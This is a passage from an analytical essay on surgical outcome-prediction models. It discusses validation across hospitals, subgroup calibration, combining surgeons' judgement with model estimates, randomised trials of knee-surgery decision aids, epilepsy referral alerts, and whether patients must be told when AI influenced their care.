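External validation and prospective evidence are both uncommon. Of the eight primary studies that Alghoul and colleagues found, two reported external validation and four contributed prospective evidence. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 studies published up to June 2023. Of these, 118 used data from a single centre and only 39 reported calibration. Another problem is that 180 used private data, so outsiders could not easily check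 the results. The search is three years old, but *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery*, a review that searched up to April 2025, also found that few studies were prospective or randomised.

Using more hospitals does not solve the problem unless the developers reserve some of them for testing. Ren and colleagues split their patients by date, so the same 14 institutions supplied the data for both training and testing. They describe the result in one place as "robust, external validation", but correctly list the lack of external validation as a limitation. The sinus network has not had an external test either.

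### Why accuracy falls elsewhere

The simplest reason the network may be less accurate at another hospital is that the patients are different. Chowdhury and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 40% of American sinus operations fail to produce a clinically significant improvement, but the figure in their test group was 19%. If a hospital where the figure is 35% used the network, and it still found 45% of the patients who would not improve and wrongly flagged 6% of the others, its accuracy would fall from 85% to 77%, even though it distinguished the two groups equally well. Its predicted chances of success would also be too high, because it learned them from patients who did better.

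Surgeons also differ between hospitals. When Ren and colleagues added the surgeon's identity to their model, it became the strongest predictor of acute kidney injury and the second strongest for almost every other complication. They left it out of the final model so that other hospitals could use the model. This reduced accuracy only slightly within the Florida data, but the predictions could still be wrong at a hospital with unusually good or bad surgeons.

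Hospitals record the same facts differently, or not at all. Kevin Huang, a neurosurgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, says in *AI can predict spine surgery risks, but can surgeons trust it?* (Becker's Spine Review) that how long a patient has been in pain may be among the most important predictors, but clinics do not record it in a standard way. MySurgeryRisk was less reliable for patients transferred from elsewhere, probably because the hospital lacked part of their medical history.

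Finally, some outcomes depend on local practice. One hospital may send a patient to intensive care as a precaution, while another with fewer beds keeps a similar patient on an ordinary ward. A model trained on data from the first would overpredict admissions at the second. Practice also changes over time. Intensive-care admissions in the Florida data rose from 8% of operations in the training period to 10% in the test period, a rise that Ren and colleagues attribute to the pandemic, when hospitals gave priority to sicker patients.

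Huang sees promise in models trained on one hospital's or even one surgeon's recent results. Such models would avoid most of these differences, but their predictions would be less precise. If a surgeon did 150 operations of one kind last year and 15 patients had complications, her underlying rate could be from about 5% to 15%. A hospital would usually do better to start with a model trained on many patients, then recalibrate it to local results.

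### Unequal care in past records

Mooney warned that a model can rate disadvantaged patients as bad candidates for surgery because similar people had worse results in the past. The sinus network could do this, since it uses household income and insurance. Income was its second most influential input by SHAP values, after the symptom score. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that income and insurance may reflect access to care rather than biology. Removing them would not necessarily help, because smoking, other illnesses or earlier treatment can often give a model much the same information.

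Subgroup calibration can reveal part of the problem. It compares predicted and observed results separately for each group, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out overall. Suppose a hospital used to give knee patients with low incomes less physiotherapy after surgery. It starts sharing physiotherapy equally, then checks its old model on the next 400 patients:

| Patients | Number | Predicted to improve | Improved |
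|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 300 | 240 (80%) | 228 (76%) |
| Low income | 100 | 56 (56%) | 68 (68%) |
| All | 400 | 296 (74%) | 296 (74%) |

The model looks perfect overall, but it underestimates the chances of patients with low incomes by 12 percentage points, more than the margin of error of about nine points. A decision threshold of 60% would therefore exclude patients whose real chance was 68%.

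This check needs enough patients in each group. The sinus test had only 20 people who did not improve, too few to divide by income. Ren and colleagues found that MySurgeryRisk ranked the risks of other patients as well as or slightly better than those of African American patients. They also compared the groups' Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. But a Brier score depends partly on how common a complication is and how well the model ranks patients, so it cannot show by itself whether the model overestimates one group's risk.

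Checking calibration within subgroups can also miss unequal care. If the hospital had never shared its physiotherapy more equally, 56% of patients with low incomes might have gone on improving, as predicted. The model would be well calibrated for both groups, but a threshold of 60% would still disadvantage patients with low incomes because their aftercare was poor. To detect this, the hospital has to compare the care each group receives as well as the groups' outcomes.

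### When surgeon and model do better together

A surgeon and a model can improve on each other if they make different mistakes. Suppose each one's estimate of a patient's risk is typically wrong by σ percentage points, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If neither is biased, the average of the two estimates is typically wrong by:

σ√[(1 + ρ) / 2]

With σ = 10, the average of the two predictions is off by about 7 points if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0). If ρ = 0.8, it is off by 9.5, hardly better than either prediction alone. Similarly, the majority vote of the six sinus surgeons was right for 76.7% of patients, about the same as their individual average, apparently because they tended to misjudge the same people.

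Surgeons and models sometimes err in opposite directions. In *Preoperative Risk Stratification in Esophageal Cancer Surgery*, a conventional risk model predicted too many complications, while all three surgeons predicted too few. None of the surgeons ranked patients significantly better or worse than the model. In a study of leg amputations covered by Yang and colleagues, a scoring tool predicted 45% fewer deaths than occurred, and senior surgeons predicted 81% more. A formula that combined the two was closer, predicting 15% fewer, but it ranked patients slightly less accurately than the senior surgeons did (AUROC 0.77 versus 0.79).

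In the five studies in Yang's review that used a formula to combine surgeons' predictions with a tool's, the combined prediction had an average AUROC 0.07 higher than the surgeons' and 0.04 higher than the tool's. Some of this gain is doubtful. One study tested its formula on the same patients it had used to adjust it. In another, adding trainees' estimates to the NSQIP calculator raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.87, although the trainees alone scored 0.56, barely better than guessing. The interval around the 0.87 ran from 0.77 to 0.97, which includes the calculator's original 0.83, so there may have been no gain.

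Another way to combine the surgeon's estimate with the model's is to show her the prediction and let her revise her estimate, but this may work less well. The four surgeons in the POTTER study ranked patients better after seeing its predictions, but not as well as POTTER did alone, presumably because they gave their own opinions too much weight. A hospital could instead ask the surgeon for her estimate first, enter it into a formula and show Carol the combined figure. This would use what the surgeon knows without giving either her or the model authority over Carol's decision.

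Another popular proposal, similar to one in the companion sinus study, is to use the model for cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people. But on the ten cases where the network's confidence was lowest, it was right 60% of the time and the surgeons averaged 55%. Ten cases prove little, but they are a reason to check that surgeons can judge the difficult patients before a hospital relies on them to do so.

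Surgeons may also improve without a model. In one study in Yang's review, surgeons predicted complications, learned the patients' outcomes, and then made predictions about a second group. Their AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.90. Only 24 surgeons made most of the predictions, so the result needs repeating. But it suggests that some of a model's advantage comes from training on every past patient's outcome, which surgeons often never learn.

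## What happened in trials when surgeons and patients saw predictions

Even a model that predicts better than a surgeon won't help patients if nobody acts differently after seeing its predictions. Randomised trials can test whether seeing a prediction makes a difference by showing it to some people and withholding it from others. Researchers in Texas and Australia ran such trials with people who, like Carol, were considering a knee replacement, and got different results.

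### The Austin knee trial

*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) tested a decision aid called Joint Insights on 201 patients with advanced osteoarthritis at a university clinic in Austin. All received digital educational material about arthritis and its treatments. The 101 patients in the intervention group also answered questions about how much lasting pain relief they wanted, how ready they were to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. They then received a personal report, which their surgeon also read before the consultation.

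The report gave the patient's chances of complications after a knee replacement and of improving by at least the minimal clinically important difference. These predictions came from a supervised model trained on more than 700,000 people who had the operation, although Jayakumar and colleagues call the simulated patient behind the report a digital twin. The model's AUROC was 0.77 for improvement and 0.72 for complications. It did not predict outcomes with exercise or tablets, so patients could not see how much more the operation would help.

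| Outcome | Education, preference questions and prediction | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality (0 to 100) | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Regret at 3 months (0 to 100) | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| Regret at 6–9 months | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Knee score at the start (100 is a perfect knee) | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Knee score at 3 months | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Knee score at 6–9 months | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Received the treatment they preferred | 91.1% | 76.0% |
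| Had a knee replacement | 24.8% | 15.0% |

The differences at three months and the difference in knee replacements (P = 0.11) could easily be due to chance. If the tool had no effect on surgery, a difference in knee replacements at least this large would appear about one time in nine. The other differences in outcome were statistically significant.

"Decision quality" here is based on only five questions about the consultation, such as whether the clinicians offered a choice, how much they discussed the reasons for and against surgery, and whether they asked what the patient wanted. The researchers left out the questionnaire's test of knowledge. Patients who had just answered questions about their preferences, and whose surgeon had the answers, would probably report more discussion of preferences whatever the model predicted. The two groups scored almost the same on another questionnaire,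 which asked how much effort clinicians made to explain and listen.

The design also favoured the tool. Patients and surgeons knew who had received the full version. Both surgeons co-wrote the paper, and one of them, Kevin Bozic, developed the tool with Jayakumar. They declare no personal financial interest in it, though their university has a royalty agreement with the company behind it. Surgeons who believe in a tool may take more care with the patients who use it. The researchers also assigned 21 patients to a group but left them out of the analysis. The trial took place at a single clinic with physiotherapists, social workers and dietary advice in the same building, and few patients elsewhere have access to all of these.

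The main limitation for the question of who should decide is that the intervention group received the preference questions and the prediction together, so the trial cannot show what the prediction did by itself. A third group that received the education and the preference questions, but no prediction, would have separated the two effects.

### A gain that surgery cannot explain

The average knee score rose by about 32 points in the intervention group and 10 in the control group. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference was 22.3 points. Extra operations cannot explain this difference. About ten more patients in every 100 had a knee replacement in the intervention group, so each extra operation would have had to add more than 220 points on a 100-point scale to account for all of it. If each added 40 points, the group's average would rise by four.

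Jayakumar and colleagues report very similar outcomes within the intervention group for patients who had surgery and those who did not. If the tool had helped surgeons choose better candidates, the patients who had surgery should have done much better than the rest of the group. The similar outcomes also suggest that three-quarters of the group improved by around 30 points without an operation. Other patients at the same clinic, with access to the same physiotherapy, improved far less.

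The researchers suggest that the tool made patients more engaged, gave them more realistic expectations and helped them keep to their treatment. This may explain part of the gain, but one report and a 24-minute consultation seem unlikely to explain all of it, particularly as the groups had hardly differed at three months. Enthusiastic surgeons may have given the intervention group more encouragement, and patients who knew they had received the full tool may have rated their knees more generously. The gain is best treated as unexplained until another clinic reproduces it.

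The size of the effect looks stranger when compared with the same group's earlier trial. In *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) tested the tool on 129 patients at the same clinic. Knee scores improved by only 4.9 points more in the intervention group, or 6.4 points after adjustment for who had surgery. That trial followed patients for only four to six months, which may explain some of the difference from the later trial.

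The two trials had more similar results on surgery. In the first, 23% of the intervention group had a knee replacement, compared with 12% of the control group. Neither trial's difference was significant, but in the two trials combined, 41 of 170 patients with the full tool had surgery (24%), compared with 22 of 160 without it (14%). The gap is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight. Nobody planned this calculation in advance, so it is only weak evidence against the common expectation that personal predictions will reduce surgery. These patients had advanced arthritis and poor knee scores, and the model may have given many of them good odds of improving after surgery.

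The researchers also introduced the tool at a second clinic, in San Antonio, and interviewed patients and staff. Bozic, Tsevat and colleagues report in *Incorporating Patient-Reported Outcomes into Shared Decision Making with Patients with Osteoarthritis* that patients there had typically heard little about rehabilitation and other non-surgical treatment. Once the clinic had the tool, patients said that clinicians explained all the options thoroughly. The clinicians, however, had a limited understanding of the algorithm and found its scores hard to discuss. They also thought the tool could help to triage patients. Neither trial examined this use, in which a tool tested as advice might determine who gets to see the surgeon.

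### Predictions without a consultation

The Australian trial comes closer to testing a prediction alone. Zhou, Patten and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis*, recruited 211 people who were considering a knee replacement. All entered their details on a website, and half then saw a score from 1 to 10, where a higher score meant the operation was more likely to improve their quality of life. They saw the score once, and the trial did not provide a clinician to discuss it. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about a predictive tool, so enthusiasm for the tool is much less likely to have affected the answers than in the Austin trial.

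The main outcome was willingness to have surgery at six months. At the start, 61.0% of the prediction group were willing, compared with 69.8% of the other group. After adjustment for this difference, the odds ratio for willingness with the prediction versus without it was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.71). In the group without predictions, 52.8% were willing at six months. From that baseline, the odds ratio would put willingness with the prediction at about 49%, with an interval of roughly 32% to 66%. The trial found no clear effect, but it could have missed a large one in either direction.

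Uneven recruitment was one of the trial's limitations. It was meant to enrol at least 169 people at each of two sites, a public hospital in Melbourne and a private health insurer. The insurer recruited 188 through its newsletter, but the hospital recruited only 23 because it had fewer joint-replacement patients during the pandemic. The hospital's patients had already seen a surgeon and were waiting for the operation, whereas the insurer's members generally had milder symptoms. With so few hospital patients, the trial provides little evidence on whether a poor prediction would change the mind of someone already on a waiting list.

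The researchers also asked which treatment people wanted:

| Preferred treatment at six months | Saw a prediction | No prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Knee replacement | 30.5% | 37.7% |
| Non-surgical treatment | 45.7% | 24.5% |
| Not sure | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| No answer | 13.3% | 12.3% |

The preference for non-surgical treatment was not quite significant after adjustment for willingness at the start (odds ratio 2.16, confidence interval 0.98 to 4.92). The fall in uncertainty was significant (odds ratio 0.36, confidence interval 0.16 to 0.76), although Zhou and colleagues give it little emphasis. The prediction seems to have helped people decide.

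Seeing the predictions may not have helped participants decide well. According to the researchers, some may have misread the scores, which would have shifted their willingness to have surgery in the wrong direction. Someone might take 1 for the top score, for instance. A sentence such as "32 of 100 patients like you had clearly improved", the format that Koliou and colleagues recommend, would be harder to misread this way. A surgeon could also have caught the mistake.

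The answers to two questions fit the view that patients should do the weighing. In the prediction group, 55.2% thought surgery was the treatment most likely to relieve their pain, compared with 45.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but a smaller share of the prediction group wanted a knee replacement. Evidently, many people believed surgery would work best and still did not want it.

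The Austin and Australian results may conflict less than they seem to. In Austin, people with badly damaged knees discussed their predictions with a surgeon, and somewhat more of them had surgery. In Australia, people with mostly milder arthritis read a score on their own, few of them scored 7 or higher, and they leaned away from surgery. Both results would make sense if patients move a little in the direction of the prediction they receive, but neither trial was large enough to confirm this.

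### Decision aids without a model

Trials of decision aids that contain no personal prediction from a model help to show how much a prediction adds. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, randomly assigned 20 Danish surgeons to use a booklet during consultations or to carry on as usual. The booklet gives every patient the same simplified statistics on risks and results, along with patients' stories and cards that compare surgery with other treatments.

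Among 581 patients with severe hip or knee arthritis, the booklet made no difference to decision quality. Under the Danish definition, which is stricter than the Austin one, a decision was good only if the patient did well on a short knowledge test and received the treatment she preferred. 43% of patients made a good decision with the booklet and 44% without it. Consultations with the booklet took about four minutes longer.

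The groups differed in their rates of surgery. Surgeons with the booklet scheduled 65% of their patients for an operation, compared with 87% for the other surgeons. Six months later the figures were 79% and 88%, a difference that could be due to chance, so the booklet may only have postponed surgery for some patients. The surgeons also chose whom to enrol, and those who had just trained in shared decision-making may have enrolled more people with a real choice to make. The knee patients in the booklet group rated their general health higher at the start (a median of 65 out of 100, against 50). Even so, operation rates changed here without a model, so a change in rates after a clinic adopts a decision aid is not enough reason to credit a model.

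A German trial had a much better result. *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement* (Lange, Deckert and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. Ten surgical centres began with usual care and switched in random order to a digital tool called EKIT. The tool shows the patient's symptoms, her hopes for the operation, and whether she meets the criteria in the German guideline, such as at least three to six months of knee pain and too little relief from other treatment. It also shows how likely each hope is to come true, but the physician supplies those estimates.

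*Facilitators and barriers to the use of a personalised digital decision aid*, an interview study of the same tool, reports the trial's main result. With EKIT, 86% of patients made a good decision, compared with 67% without it. As in Denmark, a decision counted as good if the patient passed a knowledge test and received the treatment they preferred. The German pass mark was lower, at three correct answers out of five, so the two countries' percentages are not directly comparable.

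The German result shows that a tool can improve decision quality without machine learning. A hospital that buys a model for this purpose should therefore compare it with a well-made decision aid as well as with usual care. The result does not show that surgeons' estimates are as useful as a model's, because no group used EKIT with a model's predictions instead.

Personal predictions have had mixed results elsewhere. Jayakumar and colleagues describe two Canadian trials of an online decision aid combined with a report for the surgeon on the patient's likely outcomes. In the first, decisions improved, mainly because patients knew more. In the second, there was no clear improvement in regret, satisfaction or quality of life. The Canadian researchers suspected that patients and surgeons in a busy clinic had too little time to use the material. The Austin patients who used the full tool were not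 clearly more satisfied either, but they reported less regret after six to nine months.

An American trial called ASK, which ran from 2018 to 2023, avoided one of Austin's weaknesses because no surgeon had to behave differently with alternate patients. *One report, multiple aims* explains that ASK assigned whole offices, with 36 surgeons between them, to use or not use a report that includes predicted pain and function a year after surgery. But the surgeons varied in how they used the report, so a trial of this kind tests their habits as well as the prediction.

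### Surgeons given a risk calculator

Surgeons seem harder to influence than patients. In an experiment by Sacks and colleagues, summarised in ECRI's *Use of a Risk Calculator Could Improve Judgment of Operative Risk* (2016), a national sample of American surgeons read cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. They estimated the risks and benefits of operating and of not operating, and said how likely they were to recommend an operation. A random 395 also saw figures from a risk calculator, while 384 did not. Those who saw the figures judged risk more accurately and differed less from one another, but were no more or less likely to recommend surgery.

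A better estimate need not change a decision, so surgeons who keep to their plans after seeing a prediction aren't necessarily being stubborn. Suppose a surgeon would recommend an operation as long as the risk of a serious complication was below 20%. She guesses 12%, and the calculator shows 6%. Both figures are below her limit, so she recommends surgery either way.

Risk models that estimate only the harm from surgery also leave out much of what surgeons weigh, including the benefit of operating and the danger of not operating. *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), a companion study with four written cases, found that surgeons were more likely to operate if they thought the operation would help more or that not operating was more dangerous. The perceived danger of not operating was associated with a larger difference in their decisions (32.7 percentage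 points) than the perceived benefit of operating was (18.7).

Differences in how surgeons perceived risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions. The other 61% may come from habit, training or how much risk each surgeon thinks is worth taking. If so, surgeons would still disagree about the same patient even with perfect predictions. Disagreement about how much risk is worth taking is a reason to ask the patient, although a supporter of directive use could see the remaining disagreement as a reason for a common rule.

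Two later reports on American urologists describe the same pattern. UroToday's *The Effect of Visual and Numeric Risk Information on Surgeon Behavior* covers a randomised experiment, presented in 2023, in which numbers and charts made urologists' risk estimates more alike without substantially changing their recommendations. *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making* examined a possible reason, which is that surgeons act more on their overall impression of a case, such as "too dangerous", than on the percentage, so a surgeon who learns that a risk is 8% rather than 15% can still feel that it is high.

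Written cases are a weak substitute for a consultation because they leave out the patient's questions and fear. *The value of the "Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System" (SURPAS)* reports a pilot study of another calculator in real consultations before elective surgery. In that study, 15.7% of patients but only 1.5% of clinicians said that seeing the personal risks affected their decision. The surgeons may have decided what to recommend before they opened the calculator. Compared with the calculator, patients tended to overestimate the risk and surgeons to underestimate it.

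Surgeons can also use predictions to influence patients. In interviews for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, emergency surgeons said that when they clearly favoured one treatment, they used the calculator to persuade the patient to accept it. One said a surgeon could use it to "stack the deck against surgery". Others used it to reassure patients that an operation was safer than they feared.

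A surgeon can reasonably show a patient an accurate prediction that supports her recommendation, but not if she shows predictions only when they support it. Suppose she favours surgery for 100 patients, and the calculator's predictions support surgery for 70 of them. If only those 70 see their predictions, every prediction that patients see will support the surgeon's view, and the 30 who most needed a second source of information will get none. A hospital could prevent this by showing the prediction to every patient before the surgeon makes a recommendation.

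### Alerts for epilepsy surgery

The clearest change in clinicians' behaviour comes from a trial in children with epilepsy. Surgery can help some people whose seizures persist despite drugs, but doctors often refer them late or not at all. Wissel, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Automated, machine learning-based alerts increase epilepsy surgery referrals*, tested software that searches the notes from a child's earlier visits for signs that the child might be a candidate for surgery. The researchers randomly split the children it flagged at 14 outpatient sites into two groups, and sent clinicians alerts about two-thirds of the children but not the rest.

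Cincinnati Children's, the hospital where researchers developed the system, reports in *How Machine Learning Provides Decision Support in the Early Identification* that clinicians who received an alert were three times as likely to refer the child for a surgical evaluation. The absolute increase could be small. If clinicians would otherwise refer two in every 100 flagged children, tripling the rate would add four referrals.

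The alert probably worked where the calculators did not because it reminded neurologists to consider surgery. A surgeon reading about a difficult case is already thinking about whether to operate, but a neurologist at a routine visit may not be. Neurologists seem to overlook surgery often. In *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, 13 (45%) of the patients the researchers judged eligible for evaluation had never been considered for surgery. The best language models found up to 95% of the eligible patients and correctly excluded up to 96% of the others.

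The alerts in the children's clinics were much less precise, with only about one in four correct. That is tolerable because the alerts changed decisions about referral. A child flagged by mistake has an unnecessary evaluation, after which specialists and the family still decide about surgery. The same error rate would be unacceptable in software that put children on an operating list. The trial measured referrals, so it does not show how many children went on to have surgery or had fewer seizures as a result.

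### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A clinician who sees a prediction can follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Measuring these mistakes requires knowing which predictions were right, which is easier for a diagnosis than for a decision to operate.

The study of ear images described earlier provides enough figures to estimate both. For 1,000 cases in which a clinician at first disagreed with the AI, the study's percentages work out as follows:

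| Final diagnosis | Accepted the AI's answer | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 760 | 66 |
| Wrong | 32 | 142 |

The 32 are cases of over-reliance. Most of the 142 are probably under-reliance, although the clinician and the AI may both have been wrong in some of them. If the AI was right in all 142, it was right in 902 of the disagreements and wrong in 98, which means clinicians followed about 33% of its wrong answers and rejected about 16% of its right ones.

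Clinicians were thus about twice as likely to follow a wrong answer as to reject a right one. Rejecting right answers still caused over four times as many errors as following wrong ones, because the AI was usually right. If clinicians behaved the same way with a weaker model that was right in only 600 of 1,000 disagreements, they would reject about 94 correct answers and follow about 131 wrong ones. Outcome models such as the sinus network are far less accurate than this image software, so over-reliance may be the greater danger in decisions about elective surgery.

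Surgeons do not always rely too much on a model. In the POTTER study, they apparently moved towards the model's better estimates, but not far enough. In the experiment by Sacks and colleagues, surgeons' recommendations did not change, but it is impossible to tell whether they relied on the model too little, because nobody knew which recommendations were right.

That difficulty affects every elective operation. An image of an ear has a correct diagnosis, but nobody can observe how Carol would have done with the other treatment, and the right choice also depends on what she values. Researchers could still test how surgeons react to faulty predictions. They could give surgeons the records of past patients, show some the model's real estimates and others estimates that are 20 points too high, and compare the surgeons' own estimates. If the false figures raise the surgeons' estimates by 15 points,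 the surgeons have little independent judgement of those patients to offer. The experiment would harm nobody, and it would show a hospital whether its surgeons can catch the model's errors.

### Testing a binding rule

Every trial described here tested advisory use, except the Danish and German ones, which tested tools without a model's predictions. The knee reports and risk calculators only informed people. The epilepsy alerts also prompted an action, but clinicians could ignore them. No patient lost access to surgery because of a prediction, and clinicians did not have to justify disagreeing with one.

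Requiring surgeons to act on a model's estimates would improve matters only if their recommendations had been wrong, which the experiments with written cases could not show. Supporters of directive use might attribute the modest effects to the weakness of advice, since surgeons who see better estimates may still recommend the same operations. But the epilepsy trial suggests that a well-timed reminder can change what clinicians do without compelling them.

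The UK's liver scheme is the best-documented case of directive use, but the health service introduced it everywhere at once, without a randomised comparison. A hospital could do better. Suppose it wants to test a rule that lets the model's recommendation prevail when it conflicts with the surgeon's. If the rule changed the decision for five patients in every 100, and raised each one's chance of clear improvement by 30 percentage points, the hospital's overall success rate would rise by only 1.5 points. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is roughly:

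n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of patients who improve and d is the difference to detect. With p at 68% and d at 1.5 percentage points, each group would need about 15,000 patients. This helps explain why trials measure the quality of decisions much more often than health. It is also another reason to be wary of a 22-point gain among 201 people.

A trial could be much smaller if the hospital enrolled only patients on whom the surgeon and the model disagree, and randomly assigned each to one of the two recommendations. The trial would then need to detect the full 30-point difference, which would take about 44 patients in each group with p at 50%. If the real difference were 15 points, each group would need about 175. If the surgeon and the model disagree on five in 100 patients, finding 350 would mean screening 7,000, which several hospitals together could do in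 a few years. Carol could take part only if she was willing to accept either treatment, and the hospital would have to follow the patients who did not have surgery as carefully as those who did.

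## Consent, responsibility and insurers' use of predictions

Before Carol could join a trial like this, the researchers would have to tell her about the model and ask for her consent. In ordinary care, a surgeon might look at the same prediction before the appointment, change what she recommends because of it, and never mention it to Carol.

### Whether patients must be told

According to Koliou and colleagues, "consent for medical AI" can mean consent to the operation, the patient's need to know what part AI played in the advice, or the lawful use of her health data. Most of the argument is about AI's part in the advice. American courts often ask whether information is material, meaning that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant when deciding whether to accept a procedure.

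Surveys suggest that many patients would want to know if their doctor used AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarises work by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, who cite surveys in which 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. Wanting to know doesn't mean that a patient would decide differently, however, and some patients don't want to know. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared his doctor to a plumber whose tools were none of his concern, while another wanted to be told when AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study of 1,000 people who thought disclosure mattered more when AI had contributed to the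 doctor's decision.

Countries differ on whether patients must be told that AI was used in their care. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that American consent law does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. Italy requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. That covers a hospital chatbot, but apparently not a prediction that only the surgeon sees.

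Basile, Bolcato and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm* that a surgeon who does not tell a patient that AI helped to choose the operation may deprive the patient of a reason to seek a second opinion. This could be the main value of disclosure for Carol, because a second surgeon who used the same model would be a less independent check than Carol might suppose.

### The case against a duty to disclose

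The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that doctors do nothing wrong by staying silent. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, considers several arguments for disclosure and rejects them all. The one closest to the law runs as follows:

1. A doctor must disclose whatever is material to the patient's decision.
2. Information is material if many patients would decide differently on learning it.
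3. Many patients would decide differently on learning that a model had influenced the advice.
4. Therefore, the doctor must disclose the model's influence.

Hatherley rejects the second premise because, in a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment on learning that their doctor was gay, yet the doctor would not be obliged to tell them. The example works, so surveys cannot settle what doctors must disclose. Hatherley also doubts the third premise, since nobody has shown that people who distrust algorithms also distrust doctors who use them. Even if they did, he says, this distrust is irrational and a reasonable patient would not share it. He dismisses the distrust too quickly, because a patient who learned that the sinus-surgery network had an AUROC of 0.66 would have good reason to be wary of advice based on it.

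Hatherley borrows another objection from the law professor Glenn Cohen, which is that doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and nobody expects them to list these. But a surgeon could not list all of these influences, whereas she can easily mention a percentage that changed her mind, and the patient can ask where it came from.

Supporters of disclosure also cite risks of AI, such as bias against some groups of patients. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix an unsafe model or stop using it, and that doctors do not disclose their own biases to patients. He fears that hospitals and developers would use disclosure to avoid blame by saying that the patient had been warned.

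Spector-Bagdady and London share this fear in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (2025). Patients cannot judge whether a model has been tested well enough, so their consent cannot make a badly tested one acceptable. The paper cites Cohen's view that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a doctor lacks good grounds for believing the model's advice. Ethically, though, a doctor in that position should not use the model at all.

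This is a good argument against treating disclosure as a substitute for testing, but it gives surgeons little reason to stay silent about a model that has passed its tests. Even if Carol's surgeon has excellent grounds for trusting a prediction of 32%, Carol may still need to know about it to decide whether a new knee is worth the recovery.

The argument from autonomy is harder for Hatherley to answer. Models can contain value judgements, such as a 50% decision threshold. He considers the danger to autonomy negligible as long as the doctor knows which values a system contains and discusses the options responsibly. But a surgeon who sees only "surgery not recommended" may not know what threshold produced it. If she does know, the simplest way to discuss the options responsibly is to tell Carol the threshold.

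Doctors also object to compulsory disclosure on practical grounds. In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried that it would overwhelm patients and add paperwork. One participant, a bioinformatician, asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. The comparison fails for a model that helps select patients, because its prediction affects whether a patient has the operation, whereas a suture is a detail of an operation she has already accepted.

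Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may see secrecy about the use of AI as disrespectful or self-interested. A patient who later learns that a model's prediction counted against offering her surgery may also wonder what else the surgeon didn't tell her.

Koliou and colleagues sensibly suggest that a hospital need not tell each patient that software corrected the grammar of a leaflet, but should disclose a patient-specific risk estimate or an AI-ranked list of treatments. Leivaditis and colleagues would also require more explanation the more a model influences the decision. By either standard, a surgeon who recommends for or against elective surgery partly because of a prediction should say so.

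### What a useful disclosure contains

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. It starts with the sentence "An AI system will assist your clinician; a human remains responsible for your care." The patient then gets a short label stating the system's purpose and main limitations, a link to further details, and the option of a review without AI. Finally, the clinician asks the patient to say in her own words what the AI adds.

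The structure is good, but the opening sentence would be true of almost any medical AI. Carol would not learn from it whether the prediction had supported surgery or whether her surgeon had changed her mind. Her surgeon could say, "I was inclined to recommend a new knee. A program that compares you with past patients here gave you a 32% chance of clear improvement, and that made me less sure. It doesn't predict how you would do with exercise alone."

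A surgeon can say this only if she knows what she would have recommended without the prediction, which is another reason to write down her own view first. She should also tell Carol whether the hospital has tested the model on its own patients and whether Carol's data leave the hospital. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* lists the use of data outside the institution as something clinicians should explain.

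Telling patients about a prediction takes a conversation rather than another paragraph on a consent form. Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon in Virginia, describes a similar approach to robotic surgery in Congdon (2026), *AI in the OR*. He shows patients examples of what the robot does and discusses why he wants to use it and the possible benefits and risks.

Hospitals should be careful about using a chatbot to answer patients' questions about surgery. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a test in which nine chest surgeons reviewed ChatGPT's answers to 30 common questions about lung-cancer surgery. At least one surgeon found a minor inaccuracy in every answer, and surgeons found major inaccuracies in 36.6% of the answers.

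Koliou and colleagues say the surgeon should record the estimate, its main limitations and her own interpretation of it. The record should also identify the version of the model, since an updated version could produce a different percentage for Carol a month later. These notes would matter if Carol complained about the decision.

### When the surgeon follows or overrides the model

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty, and that this caused the patient's injury. Courts therefore judge whether the surgeon acted reasonably given what she knew or should have known, not directly whether the model was right.

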